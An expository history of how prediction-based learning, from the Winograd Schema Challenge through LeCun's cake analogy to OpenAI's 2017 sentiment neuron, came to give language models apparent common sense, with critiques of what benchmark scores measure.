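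Another concern was that networks learned superficial patterns. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the passages given to sixteen question-answering programs, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus also argued, following Chomsky, that a network which treats a sentence as a flat string of words cannot properly represent clauses inside clauses. A reader has to see the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" to work out who is leaving whom.

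Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. He thought this had little practical importance, because data are never infinite. It was still an open question how far a very large supply of text could substitute for an infinite one.

### From chance to 90%

The first contest took place in New York in July 2016. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that four teams entered six programs. The opening round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from books, because these are easier to collect than schemas. In one, programs had to work out what "it" refers to when a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". To win the $25,000 prize, a program had to score at least 90% in both this round and a second round of true schemas. The best score was 48%, or 58%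 after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files, so they never held the second round. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) had tried out a larger set of questions on 21 volunteers, who agreed with the intended answers 91% of the time.

Two years later, two researchers at Google stopped trying to supply common sense separately. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate and asked a language model which sentence was more probable. They scored a candidate c by

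$$\text{score}(c) = P(\text{words after the pronoun} \mid \text{words before it},\ c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives these probabilities to the end of the trophy sentence:

| Text so far | "is too big" | "is too small" |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase | 0.004 | 0.005 |

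The program chooses the trophy for "big" and the suitcase for "small". Comparing the probabilities of the whole sentences usually worked less well. If the model gave "the suitcase" five times the probability of "the trophy" at that point because the phrase is more common, this comparison would favour the suitcase for both words.

The method follows from the idea that prediction draws on understanding. Mahoney had argued that a good compressor must assign a higher probability to a boat going through a lock than to a boat going through a padlock, and the trophy sentences require a similar judgement. The designers' argument about "given" and "received" was sound for a program that counts which words occur near each other, but it did not cover a model that conditions each word on everything before it in the sentence.

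Trinh and Le used LSTMs, the type of neural network with a memory that cmix also contains. Fourteen of them together answered 63.7% of 273 schema questions correctly, against 52.8% for the previous best program, which used three databases of hand-collected knowledge. Guessing would get about 137 right, give or take 8, and the networks got 174, so luck is not a plausible explanation. However, Trinh and Le had selected some of the web pages in the training text because they shared many short word sequences with the test questions. Ten networks trained without those pages scored 61.5%, so the pages helped but were not essential.

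They also checked which words had decided the answers. In 115 of 178 correct answers, the changed word was among the two that most favoured the right candidate. Trinh and Le took this as strong evidence of a good grasp of common sense. The result shows that the networks were responding to the relevant word, but a network could do that and still be unable to use the same fact about sizes in any other task. Four months later Walid Saba, in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), alleged three serious flaws in their work and denied that data-driven methods could be serious models of commonsense reasoning.

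Scores then rose quickly, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) records. Its five co-authors included Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, and Marcus. The table shows the main results. WinoGrande is a set of about 44,000 similar problems that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected from paid online workers. They then used a program to remove items that a simple classifier could solve.

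| Year | System | Extra training on similar problems | 273 original questions | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | no | 57.1% | |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's networks | no | 63.7% | |
| 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI's next-word predictor | no | 70.7% | |
| 2019 | BERT, Google's model | yes | 72.5% | |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, Facebook's version of BERT | yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
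| 2020 | GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2 | no | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5, another Google model | yes | | 91.3% |
| | People | | 92.1% (on 143 of them) | 94% |

BERT and RoBERTa also learn by prediction, filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-3's result is the most telling here because it came within two points of RoBERTa on the original questions without RoBERTa's tens of thousands of practice problems.

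### What the scores measured

Some people had warned the designers from the start. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques that solved the pronoun problem but not the problem of understanding. In April Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that a smart graduate student with enough resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his fine-tuned BERT scored 72.5%.

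Kocijan and colleagues accept that programs have beaten the challenge but deny that this shows common sense. They cite Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 blamed the apparent progress on lax scoring, clues left in the questions and knowledge that leaked from large training sets. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the accuracy of existing models fell significantly.

There was certainly some leakage. The designers' claim that the test was Google-proof assumed that nobody had posted the answers online, but they had published the collection on the web themselves. Trinh and Le found some of the other pronoun problems in their web text and removed them. Six problems in a popular practice set are nearly identical to test questions, which could account for about two points of a score. Memorising the published questions cannot fully explain the results, though, because RoBERTa also scored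 89% on a version drawn from schemas that the designers had never released, on which people score about 96%.

Word association was also enough to solve some of the 273 questions. Paul Trichelair and colleagues identified 37 such questions. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner must now get "it" repaired. People often speak of repairing roofs but rarely of repairing trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average 57%, about what the 2018 program with hand-written rules scored but far below 88%.

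WinoGrande was meant to be harder to game, but it had faults of its own. In one item, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. Word association is again enough to answer it. Pairing the sentences was supposed to make shallow clues useless, but filtering often removed one sentence of a pair, and more than half of the remaining questions had no partner.

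Testing models on explanations gave the sceptics better evidence. Other researchers collected correct and incorrect explanations for the answers to the schemas, and models that chose the right answer often failed to choose the right explanation. In 2013, Charles Ortiz, one of the contest's organisers, had suggested requiring explanations. The designers decided against it because they saw no clear way to grade them. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), requiring explanations would also have made the questions harder to write.

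The reply's most persuasive point is that the test was easier than the ability it was meant to measure. Kocijan and his co-authors write that it was a mistake to assume that a program needs common sense, and the ability to reason with it, to work out what a pronoun refers to. People may use their knowledge of containers to understand the trophy sentence, but a machine can resolve the pronoun in another way and might still be unable to plan how to pack a suitcase. The schemas also cover little of what people know. Hardly any involve reasoning about one person's beliefs about another's beliefs, and none concern ethical choices.

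The sceptics' forecast of what programs could learn from text was wrong. The designers had thought hand-coded knowledge was the most likely way to pass, but programs trained on prediction passed within a decade. The results support the measurement claim, because larger and better text predictors generally scored higher. They give the sufficiency claim much less support, because a program can answer nearly all the questions and still lack most of general intelligence. But the designers had said in advance that a program that passed would very probably be showing behaviour we call thinking, and they withdrew that statement only after programs passed.

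### Marcus's objections since 2018

Marcus's concern about learning from definitions has held up worst. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 a one-line definition of a made-up word and asked for a sentence using it, and its answers were generally good. Current chatbots would have no trouble with "schmister". But they first need an enormous amount of text, about half a trillion words for GPT-3, and Marcus was right that people learn language from far less. Chatbots also routinely handle embedded clauses and the difference between John's two promises, although nobody built sentence structure into them.

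His concern about superficial patterns has held up better. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested lost accuracy, and the worst lost about 65 percentage points. Newer models have replaced those, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to systems of 2026, but the experiment shows that the fault Jia and Liang found persisted through years of rapid progress.

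Deep learning has not hit a wall where Marcus expected it to. Networks of the kind he criticised kept improving for years as companies gave them more text and computing power, and they now write much of the software at some of the companies that build them. His claim that deep learning needs a supplement is harder to judge. Chatbots now use search engines and run ordinary programs to do calculations, and in 2025 Marcus presented this as a vindication of the hybrid systems he had long recommended. It vindicates them only partly, because a neural network writes the program and decides when to run it. The network learned to do so from text and reinforcement learning, without the hand-coded common sense that Levesque and his co-authors had thought the most likely way to succeed.

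## Yann LeCun and the case for predictive learning, 2015–2017

Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks for images, agreed with the sceptics that machines lacked common sense. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) illustrated the problem with the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase. Levesque had expected people to write common sense down for machines, but LeCun wanted machines to acquire it by watching the world and predicting what they would see. He defined common sense as the ability to fill in blanks. For example, someone who reads "Mike picked up his bag and left the room" knows where the bag is now without being told.

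### The cake

LeCun made the case in his December 2016 keynote at NIPS, the main annual machine learning conference. He said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. In the talk's abstract, *Predictive Learning* (NeurIPS), he noted that nearly every successful system of the time used supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce labels that people have attached to the data. He preferred to call unsupervised learning "predictive learning", and by 2019 he had renamed it self-supervised learning, according to *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (Peng, 2019).

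The proportions came from an argument about information. LeCun held that the number of examples a network needs depends on how much each example asks it to predict, and he compared the three kinds of learning on that basis:

| Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry: reinforcement learning | A reward that arrives once in a while | A few bits, for some samples |
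| Icing: supervised learning | A category or a few numbers supplied by people | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Cake: predictive learning | Any part of the input from any other part | Millions of bits |

The lower figure for supervised learning matches a label that picks one of 1,000 categories, which carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. An uncompressed colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.6 million bits, so a network that predicts the next frame receives far more feedback than one that only names what is in it.

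LeCun conceded that these were "unreliable bits". A network can learn from a frame only what it failed to predict, and most of a frame repeats the one before it. Much of the rest is noise, such as the exact flicker of leaves in the wind. Rudiak-Gould had made the same complaint about compressing Wikipedia, and it applies more strongly to video. The gap between predictive learning (the cake) and supervised learning (the icing) is probably real, but much smaller than the table suggests.

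LeCun denied that the cherry was a jab at reinforcement learning, noting that his own laboratory had just won a contest for programs that play the video game Doom. He objected to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn rewards, without learning how its world works. He thought it worked in games but not in reality, where each trial takes time and a bad one can break something. In *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans?*, LeCun also objected to the number of trials it needs. His proposed agent would simulate the world internally, predict how well each possible action would meet its objective, and choose the best. This is roughly the plan of Hutter's AIXI, with a learned network in place of the sum over programs. So although LeCun called prediction the essence of intelligence, he too added a planner and an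 objective.

Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. His example was hindsight experience replay, which gets a reward from a failed attempt by treating the outcome as if it had been the goal. A robot arm that pushes a puck to the right instead of the left has still learned how to push a puck to the right. This method raises the number of useful bits per trial, so Abbeel was accepting LeCun's measure and disputing only how many bits a trial could provide.

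### Hinton's synapses and seconds

LeCun backed his argument with one that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had given on Reddit in 2014 and had been making since the late 1970s. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds (32 years, so the figure is a round one). If experience has to set every synapse, it must supply

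$$\frac{10^{14} \text{ synapses}}{10^{9} \text{ seconds}} = 10^{5} \text{ constraints per second}$$

Teaching provides far less information than this. Suppose a parent named one of 1,000 objects every second for the whole 32 years. At 10 bits a name, the child would receive 10¹⁰ bits, or one bit for every 10,000 synapses. Hinton concluded that only the senses provide enough information, so the brain must do a great deal of unsupervised learning. LeCun (2016), in his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, put the number of synapses at 10¹⁵, which would reduce the parent's contribution to one bit for every 100,000 synapses.

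The weak step in Hinton's argument is the assumption that experience has to set every synapse. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, far too few to specify 10¹⁴ connections one by one. But genes could supply wiring rules that leave much less for experience to set. A network can also work well with many more parameters than its data strictly determine. Hinton's argument shows that labels could not set every connection in a brain-sized network that starts from nothing, but it doesn't establish whether the brain starts that way.

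Another objection at the time, made in O'Reilly's *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, was that people do surprisingly little unsupervised learning outside a few important stages of life, since somebody usually shows or tells them things. This describes school well, but not how an infant learns that objects fall, which was the kind of learning LeCun cared about.

In their 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that unsupervised learning had revived the field in 2006, when researchers found that they could train a deep network one layer at a time without labels. Purely supervised training had since overtaken this approach, but they expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term", because people and animals discover the structure of the world by observing it.

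In their 2015 review "Deep learning", LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton predicted that recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, would understand documents much better once they learned to attend selectively to parts of them. Attention did become central, and the transformer, introduced in 2017, kept it and dropped the recurrence. The review did not connect this forecast to its other prediction, that unsupervised learning would become far more important, but large language models later combined the two by training attention networks on unlabelled text.

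They also predicted that much of the progress in vision would come from networks that use reinforcement learning to decide where to look. That prediction has so far been less accurate, since most vision systems still process the whole image at once.

### Averaged futures

LeCun argued that most learning is predictive, and he and two colleagues tried to train a network to predict video. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) explains why the obvious method, minimising the squared difference between each predicted pixel and the real one, gives blurred pictures. In a row of three pixels, for example, a white ball (1) on a black background (0) might start in the middle and be equally likely to roll one pixel left or right. The network minimises its expected error by predicting 0.5 for both outer pixels, so it shows a grey ball in each position.

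| Predicted row | Error if the ball goes left | Error if it goes right | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the left (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ball on the right (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Half a ball on each side (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an object in a video could move left or right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which shows a faint grey copy of the object on each side. That image never occurs. In real video, thousands of pixels each have several possible futures, so the average is a blur that gets worse the further ahead the network predicts.

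Minimising the absolute difference instead of the square makes the network predict the median of the possible values, which helps somewhat. But if the ball has three equally likely destinations, each pixel is black in at least two of the three cases, so the median frame has no ball in it.

Mathieu and colleagues added two remedies. The first was a penalty for errors in the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which discourages soft edges. The second was adversarial training, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced the year before. A second network learns to distinguish real continuations from generated ones, and the first learns to generate continuations that the second classifies as real. The second network can easily identify the blurred average as generated, but not a ball clearly on the left or clearly on the right. Because the first network can also pass this test with frames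 that have little to do with the real ones, Mathieu and colleagues kept the ordinary pixel error as part of the training.

They trained on sports clips and tested on 378 videos of people doing various activities, scoring only the parts of the picture that moved. Scores are in decibels, and a score three decibels higher means about half the squared error.

| Method | Next frame | The frame after that |
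|---|---|---|
| Network trained on squared error | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Network trained on absolute error | 28.7 | 23.8 |
| Both remedies together | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| Both remedies, with extra training on similar videos | 32.0 | 28.9 |
| Copying the last frame | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Moving each pixel along its recent path | 31.6 | 28.2 |

The network trained on squared error did worse than a program that just copies the last frame. Oddly, networks trained by every other method also beat it on a score that is itself based on squared error. The best network was only slightly better than the older method of extrapolating each pixel's motion. When Mathieu and colleagues had smaller networks predict eight frames at once, copying the last frame beat all of them by a wide margin.

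Their adversarial network also produced a single future. They fed it random noise, which could have let it generate alternatives, but noticed no difference. Its one plausible outcome was sharper than an average of the possible outcomes, but didn't show what the others were or how likely they were. When they used it to predict further ahead, its pictures stayed realistic but stopped resembling what happened. In his 2017 slides LeCun called adversarial training the key to prediction under uncertainty, but admitted that his group was "far from a complete solution".

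### Prediction inside a game-playing agent

DeepMind tested a different use of prediction, to help an agent that learns from reward. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, started from A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, and gave it extra things to learn from the same stream of images. The resulting agent, UNREAL, played Labyrinth, a set of 13 three-dimensional levels seen in first person. In the maze levels, the agent gets 1 point for an apple and 10 for reaching the goal, so it can wander for a long time with no reward to learn from.

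The first extra task was pixel control. The program divided the picture into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and learned, for each cell, which actions would change it most. The second task was to predict from three frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare, the program chose these examples from its stored memories so that half of them contained one. The third task was further practice at estimating future reward, using replayed memories. The extra tasks only shaped the network that the program used for playing, and it never acted directly on what it learned about pixels.

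UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on Labyrinth, against 54% for A3C. Jaderberg and colleagues describe this as more than double A3C's score, which is true of the medians (92% and 45%) but not of the averages. UNREAL reached A3C's best performance with about a tenth of the experience. Across 57 Atari games, its mean score was 880% of the human score and its median was 250%, so a few games account for much of the mean.

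This supports LeCun's argument that reward alone gives too little to learn from, but it gives less support to his claim that predicting any part of the input will do. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two simpler tasks. Predicting how the pixels would change helped less than learning to control them. Reconstructing the image sped up early learning but left the agent with a lower final score than plain A3C. They suspected that it made the network attend to walls and textures rather than the apples that mattered, which were seldom in view. To explain why control might be better, they imagined a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. It has to learn to pick things up, to crawl, and to cry until a parent brings the red toy, but it needs none of these skills to reproduce a red picture.

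### Why text came first

These researchers mostly expected the useful data to come from the senses. Hinton's argument was about perceptual input, including the sense of where one's limbs are. Mathieu and colleagues chose video because it was available in almost unlimited supply, and DeepMind's agents learned from images and actions. LeCun also included text, listing "images, videos and text" in his keynote abstract and missing words among the blanks to fill, but the systems he showed predicted falling blocks and video frames.

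The breakthrough for predictive learning came with text. In 2017, OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of product reviews and found that it had learned to recognise their sentiment. The following year, Google trained BERT to fill in hidden words, a task that nearly matches LeCun's definition of common sense. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that self-supervised learning had been enormously successful with language and, more recently, with images.

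Language models avoid the blur because they can assign probabilities to several possible next words. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely to follow "She drank a cup of". A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit whichever word comes next. A model that gives "tea" 0.99 and "coffee" 0.01 loses almost nothing when the word is "tea" and 6.6 bits when it is "coffee", an average of 3.3 bits. The accurate probabilities therefore give the lowest average loss. The model also cannot output a blend of the two words, because no word lies halfway between them. To write a continuation, the program samples one of the words and predicts the next word given that choice, so it does not mix the two possible continuations.

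Language models can predict the next word because the list of possible words is short enough to give each one a probability. A video patch of 32 by 32 grey pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible values, too many to list. In 2014, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook tried to apply the same method to video by sorting small image patches into a fixed set of clusters and predicting the next cluster as if it were a word. They had to average 64 overlapping versions of each picture to hide the joins between patches, which made the pictures blurry again.

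Images can be predicted in the same way as text. In 2016 DeepMind researchers generated sharp images by predicting one pixel at a time, with a probability for each shade. Predictions blur when a network is trained to give one best guess where several answers are possible. Even without blur, most of a pixel predictor's capacity goes to details such as grass and wallpaper, whereas somebody thought each word of a text worth writing. A video frame contains far more bits than a page of a novel, but a much larger share of the novel's bits carries meaning. This is probably the main reason prediction has worked better on text than on images and video.

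### LeCun's later work

After pixel prediction failed, LeCun proposed in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, that machines should predict a summary of their input instead of the raw input. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, one network turns the visible part of a scene into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the hidden part. A third network predicts the second list from the first, and training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the actual one. The networks can leave out details such as individual leaves because they don't have to reproduce the image.

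The two networks could end up leaving out everything. If both output the same list of zeros for every scene, the prediction is perfect but useless. Designers prevent this in various ways, for instance by letting the second network change only slowly, as a running average of the first, or by penalising lists that do not vary from scene to scene. The rolling ball is still a problem. Its direction may matter, and a predictor that outputs one list will either average the two possible directions or ignore them, so LeCun's design includes an extra variable to represent whatever the past does not determine.

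JEPA also lacks the link between prediction and lossless compression that connects Shannon to Mahoney and Hutter. It assigns no probability to the actual pixels, so it has no log loss on the data and cannot be used as a lossless compressor or ranked by compression score. LeCun still believed that prediction is the route to intelligence, but he had given up the measure that made this belief testable.

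The best evidence for the approach so far is V-JEPA 2, which Meta (formerly Facebook) released in 2025. Meta's researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, picking up and moving unfamiliar objects by simulating the results of different movements and choosing the best. This is the agent LeCun had sketched in 2017, though it works on a narrow set of tasks. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build world models.

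LeCun has since become the best-known critic of large language models among the founders of deep learning, and in 2026 he still maintained that they will not reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments derives from Hinton's. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as the text used to train the largest language models. This comparison has the same problem with unreliable bits, since most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. Also, people blind from birth receive none of this data and are no less intelligent.

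Another of LeCun's arguments has failed. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said everyone knows that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but no language model would ever learn this because no text explains it. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. He may still be right that text alone is a slow way to learn about the physical world, and robots remain far behind chatbots. But he has repeatedly underestimated what a network can infer from text, which is odd given how early he argued that prediction would produce common sense.

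### How large the cherry became

The cake's proportions resemble how computing was later divided in training the first chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2022 that pretraining GPT-3 by next-word prediction had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second). Fine-tuning it on human-written answers took 4.9, and reinforcement learning from human ratings took 60. Pretraining, the cake in LeCun's analogy, therefore used about 98% of the total, while fine-tuning, the icing, used about 0.1% and reinforcement learning, the cherry, used under 2%.

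The cherry has since grown a great deal. The figures come from the companies themselves, and few have published any:

| Model | Share of reinforcement learning | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | About 5% of the combined cost of the model and its base | DeepSeek |
| Grok 4, 2025 | About half of training compute | xAI, in a chart at the launch |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | More than half | Cursor, as relayed by Digital Applied |

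The last row needs caution because its source, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), is a marketing firm's article. Composer is also a programming model, so its proportions may not hold for general models. Other reports also suggest a large role for reinforcement learning, but they don't give a share. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, to reinforcement learning and other later training on a single base model, GPT-4o. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, says most of its work is now for reinforcement learning.

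In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI warns that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning's share of the computing also differs from its share of the cost. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of those ranges, if a model's training calculations are split equally between the two, reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time and accounts for two thirds of the cost.

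None of this contradicts LeCun's count of bits. Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens while attempting a programming task and then learns only whether its program passed the tests, which is at most one bit of information. Predicting 50,000 tokens of existing text, at roughly two bits each, would have given it 100,000 bits. Reinforcement learning, the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, still provides as small a share of the information as he claimed, even where it takes half the computing.

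LeCun, or perhaps his listeners, wrongly concluded from his cake analogy that reinforcement learning deserved little of the training budget because its reward signal carries so few bits. Those bits indicate whether the model did what somebody wanted, which it cannot learn directly from predicting text. The reward is also useless without predictive learning. A network that has never learned to predict code will not write a program that passes the tests, however many times it tries, so there is no success for the reward to reinforce.

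## OpenAI's 2017 character predictor that learned sentiment

While LeCun's group was still struggling to predict video, researchers at OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, tried predictive learning on text. They trained a neural network only to guess the next character of Amazon product reviews. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reports that the network also learned to tell praise from complaint, although its training text had no labels. This was the first large experiment on whether learning to predict text produces some understanding of it.

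The 2017 predictor had two small forerunners. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in short sentences made from 29 words. He told it nothing about grammar, but its internal activity came to separate nouns from verbs and living things from objects. A few years later, in *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, the Munich researchers Schmidhuber and Heil had a network estimate the probability of each next character in German newspaper articles. They passed the estimates to a standard coder, which produced smaller files than gzip. Schmidhuber and Heil published a fuller version in 1996, and Mahoney (2000) followed their approach two years before he began PAQ.

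### A month of reading reviews

Earlier networks that learned from unlabelled text had done worse at classifying sentences than networks trained on labelled ones. One well-known method learned from novels by predicting the sentences before and after each sentence. Radford and colleagues suspected that such networks were too small, and that novels had little in common with the product reviews used to test them. They therefore trained their network on 82 million Amazon reviews written between 1996 and 2014, about 38 billion characters.

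Their network was a variant of the LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units, each holding a number that changes with every character. It was trained on one pass through the reviews, which took a month on four GPUs. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data* gives its size as 86 million parameters, or 345 MB. The network reached 1.12 bits per character, so even when compressed with its own predictions, the reviews would fill about 5.3 GB, far more than it could store.

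### One unit for sentiment

To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues stopped training it and fed it sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. They recorded the 4,096 numbers it held after the last character of each sentence, then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of those numbers. They penalised the classifier for the total size of its weights, which pushes the weights on unhelpful numbers to zero.

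OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them tracked sentiment almost by itself. On full-length IMDB film reviews, that unit's final values formed two clearly separate groups, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. Classifying the reviews by this value alone was 92.3% accurate, and using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.9%.

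The unit's value also changed as the network read. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although the words "in the film" are neutral.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match an earlier network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. With all the labels, it set a new record. The table compares it with the best other result that Radford and colleagues list for each test.

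| Test | Text | OpenAI's network | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Stanford film sentences | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Positive or negative | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Positive or negative | Sentences about products | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Positive or negative | Full IMDB reviews | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Positive or negative | Yelp reviews of businesses | 95.2% | 95.6% |
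| Subjective or objective | Sentences | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Polarity of opinions | Phrases | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Same meaning or not | Pairs of sentences | 75.0% | 77.4% |

The score on product sentences is somewhat weaker evidence because the test almost certainly overlaps with the Amazon training text. Recognising sentiment is also a modest kind of understanding. A classifier that counts word triples got 91.9% on the IMDB reviews, half a point below the single unit, though it needed many thousands of labels.

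### Setting the unit by hand

A unit can track sentiment without the network using it, so Radford and colleagues had the network write new reviews with the unit fixed at +1 or −1. At +1 it wrote favourable reviews, such as one that begins "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about blank packages and things that did not fit. Some of the negative samples still contained a word of praise, perhaps because the training text has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The experiment is good evidence that the network used the unit to choose its next characters.

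Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the network had learned sentiment so cleanly, but thought the most likely reason was that sentiment helps to predict a review. Suppose a reviewer complains about a charger and then writes "This product is". A network that has kept track of the complaint might give "terrible" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.02 for a network that has not. If the next word is "terrible", the first network needs 3.3 fewer bits to encode it, and similar savings recur throughout a review. Researchers had already found LSTM units that track whether the text is inside a quotation, which helps a network predict the closing mark.

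The samples also show that good prediction was still far from general intelligence. The network reached 1.12 bits per character, below Mahoney's threshold of 1.3, though probably on easier text than his. Yet one review it generated praises the look of some weapons and ends "A must watch for any man who love Chess!"

### Weak results outside reviews

The network did best on short reviews, and its advantage disappeared elsewhere. On Yelp, its accuracy improved by little more than one percentage point as the number of labeled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues explained that business reviews depend on things like hospitality and location, which seldom come up in product reviews. They also thought a network working one character at a time gave too much weight to the last few sentences of a long document.

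The network did worst on a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning. The sentences describe pictures and videos, as in "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", and the network's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with people's, compared with 0.87 for the best competing method. Radford and colleagues concluded that a network's knowledge depends heavily on its training text, and they recommended a wider mix of text. This fits their explanation for the sentiment unit, since a network learns what lowers its loss on the text it reads, and knowing about sea turtles does little to help it predict product reviews.

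### How much the unit mattered

OpenAI's post said the unit contained "almost all of the sentiment signal". Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training the classifier without the unit, and then with nothing else:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Products | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
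| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the unit made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew a thousand random groups of 100 units, and most of these groups beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford sentences. So OpenAI was wrong that one unit held nearly all the network's information about sentiment. But the result also strengthens the main finding, because it means prediction had spread that information through much of the network. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, a sentiment unit appeared again, with its sign reversed, as it had in a reproduction by the chip company Nvidia. They tested only classifiers trained on most of each data set, so their work does not show how well the unit does with a dozen labels or how it affects the text the network generates.

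They also found a more damaging weakness in the full classifier, which relied heavily on the last words of a text. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence cut its accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%, about the level of guessing. One extra word barely affected the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten cut accuracy to 50.3%. The extra words did little harm when the classifier used each unit's average over the whole text instead of its final value.

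Later research on larger models suggests why both OpenAI and its critics found what they did. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a range of models, a single direction mostly captures sentiment. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of many units, and OpenAI's unit is roughly the case where one unit has most of the weight. Changing the models' activity along this direction changed their answers, including on the Stanford sentences. Many parts of a model contribute to the direction. The paper describes one neuron that seems to respond to "however" when it follows something negative, and another that responds to negative words after a contraction of "not". These findings are fairly good evidence for OpenAI's 2017 guess that its result was a general property of certain large networks that learn by prediction.

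### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who co-wrote both the paper and the post, became the best-known advocate of the view that predicting text requires understanding the world. The two 2017 texts claim much less. They say that next-step prediction can produce useful internal representations, that this surprised the researchers, and that it might also work on video. Neither says that a good enough text predictor would be generally intelligent. The paper cites Hutter's contest only for its small test file.

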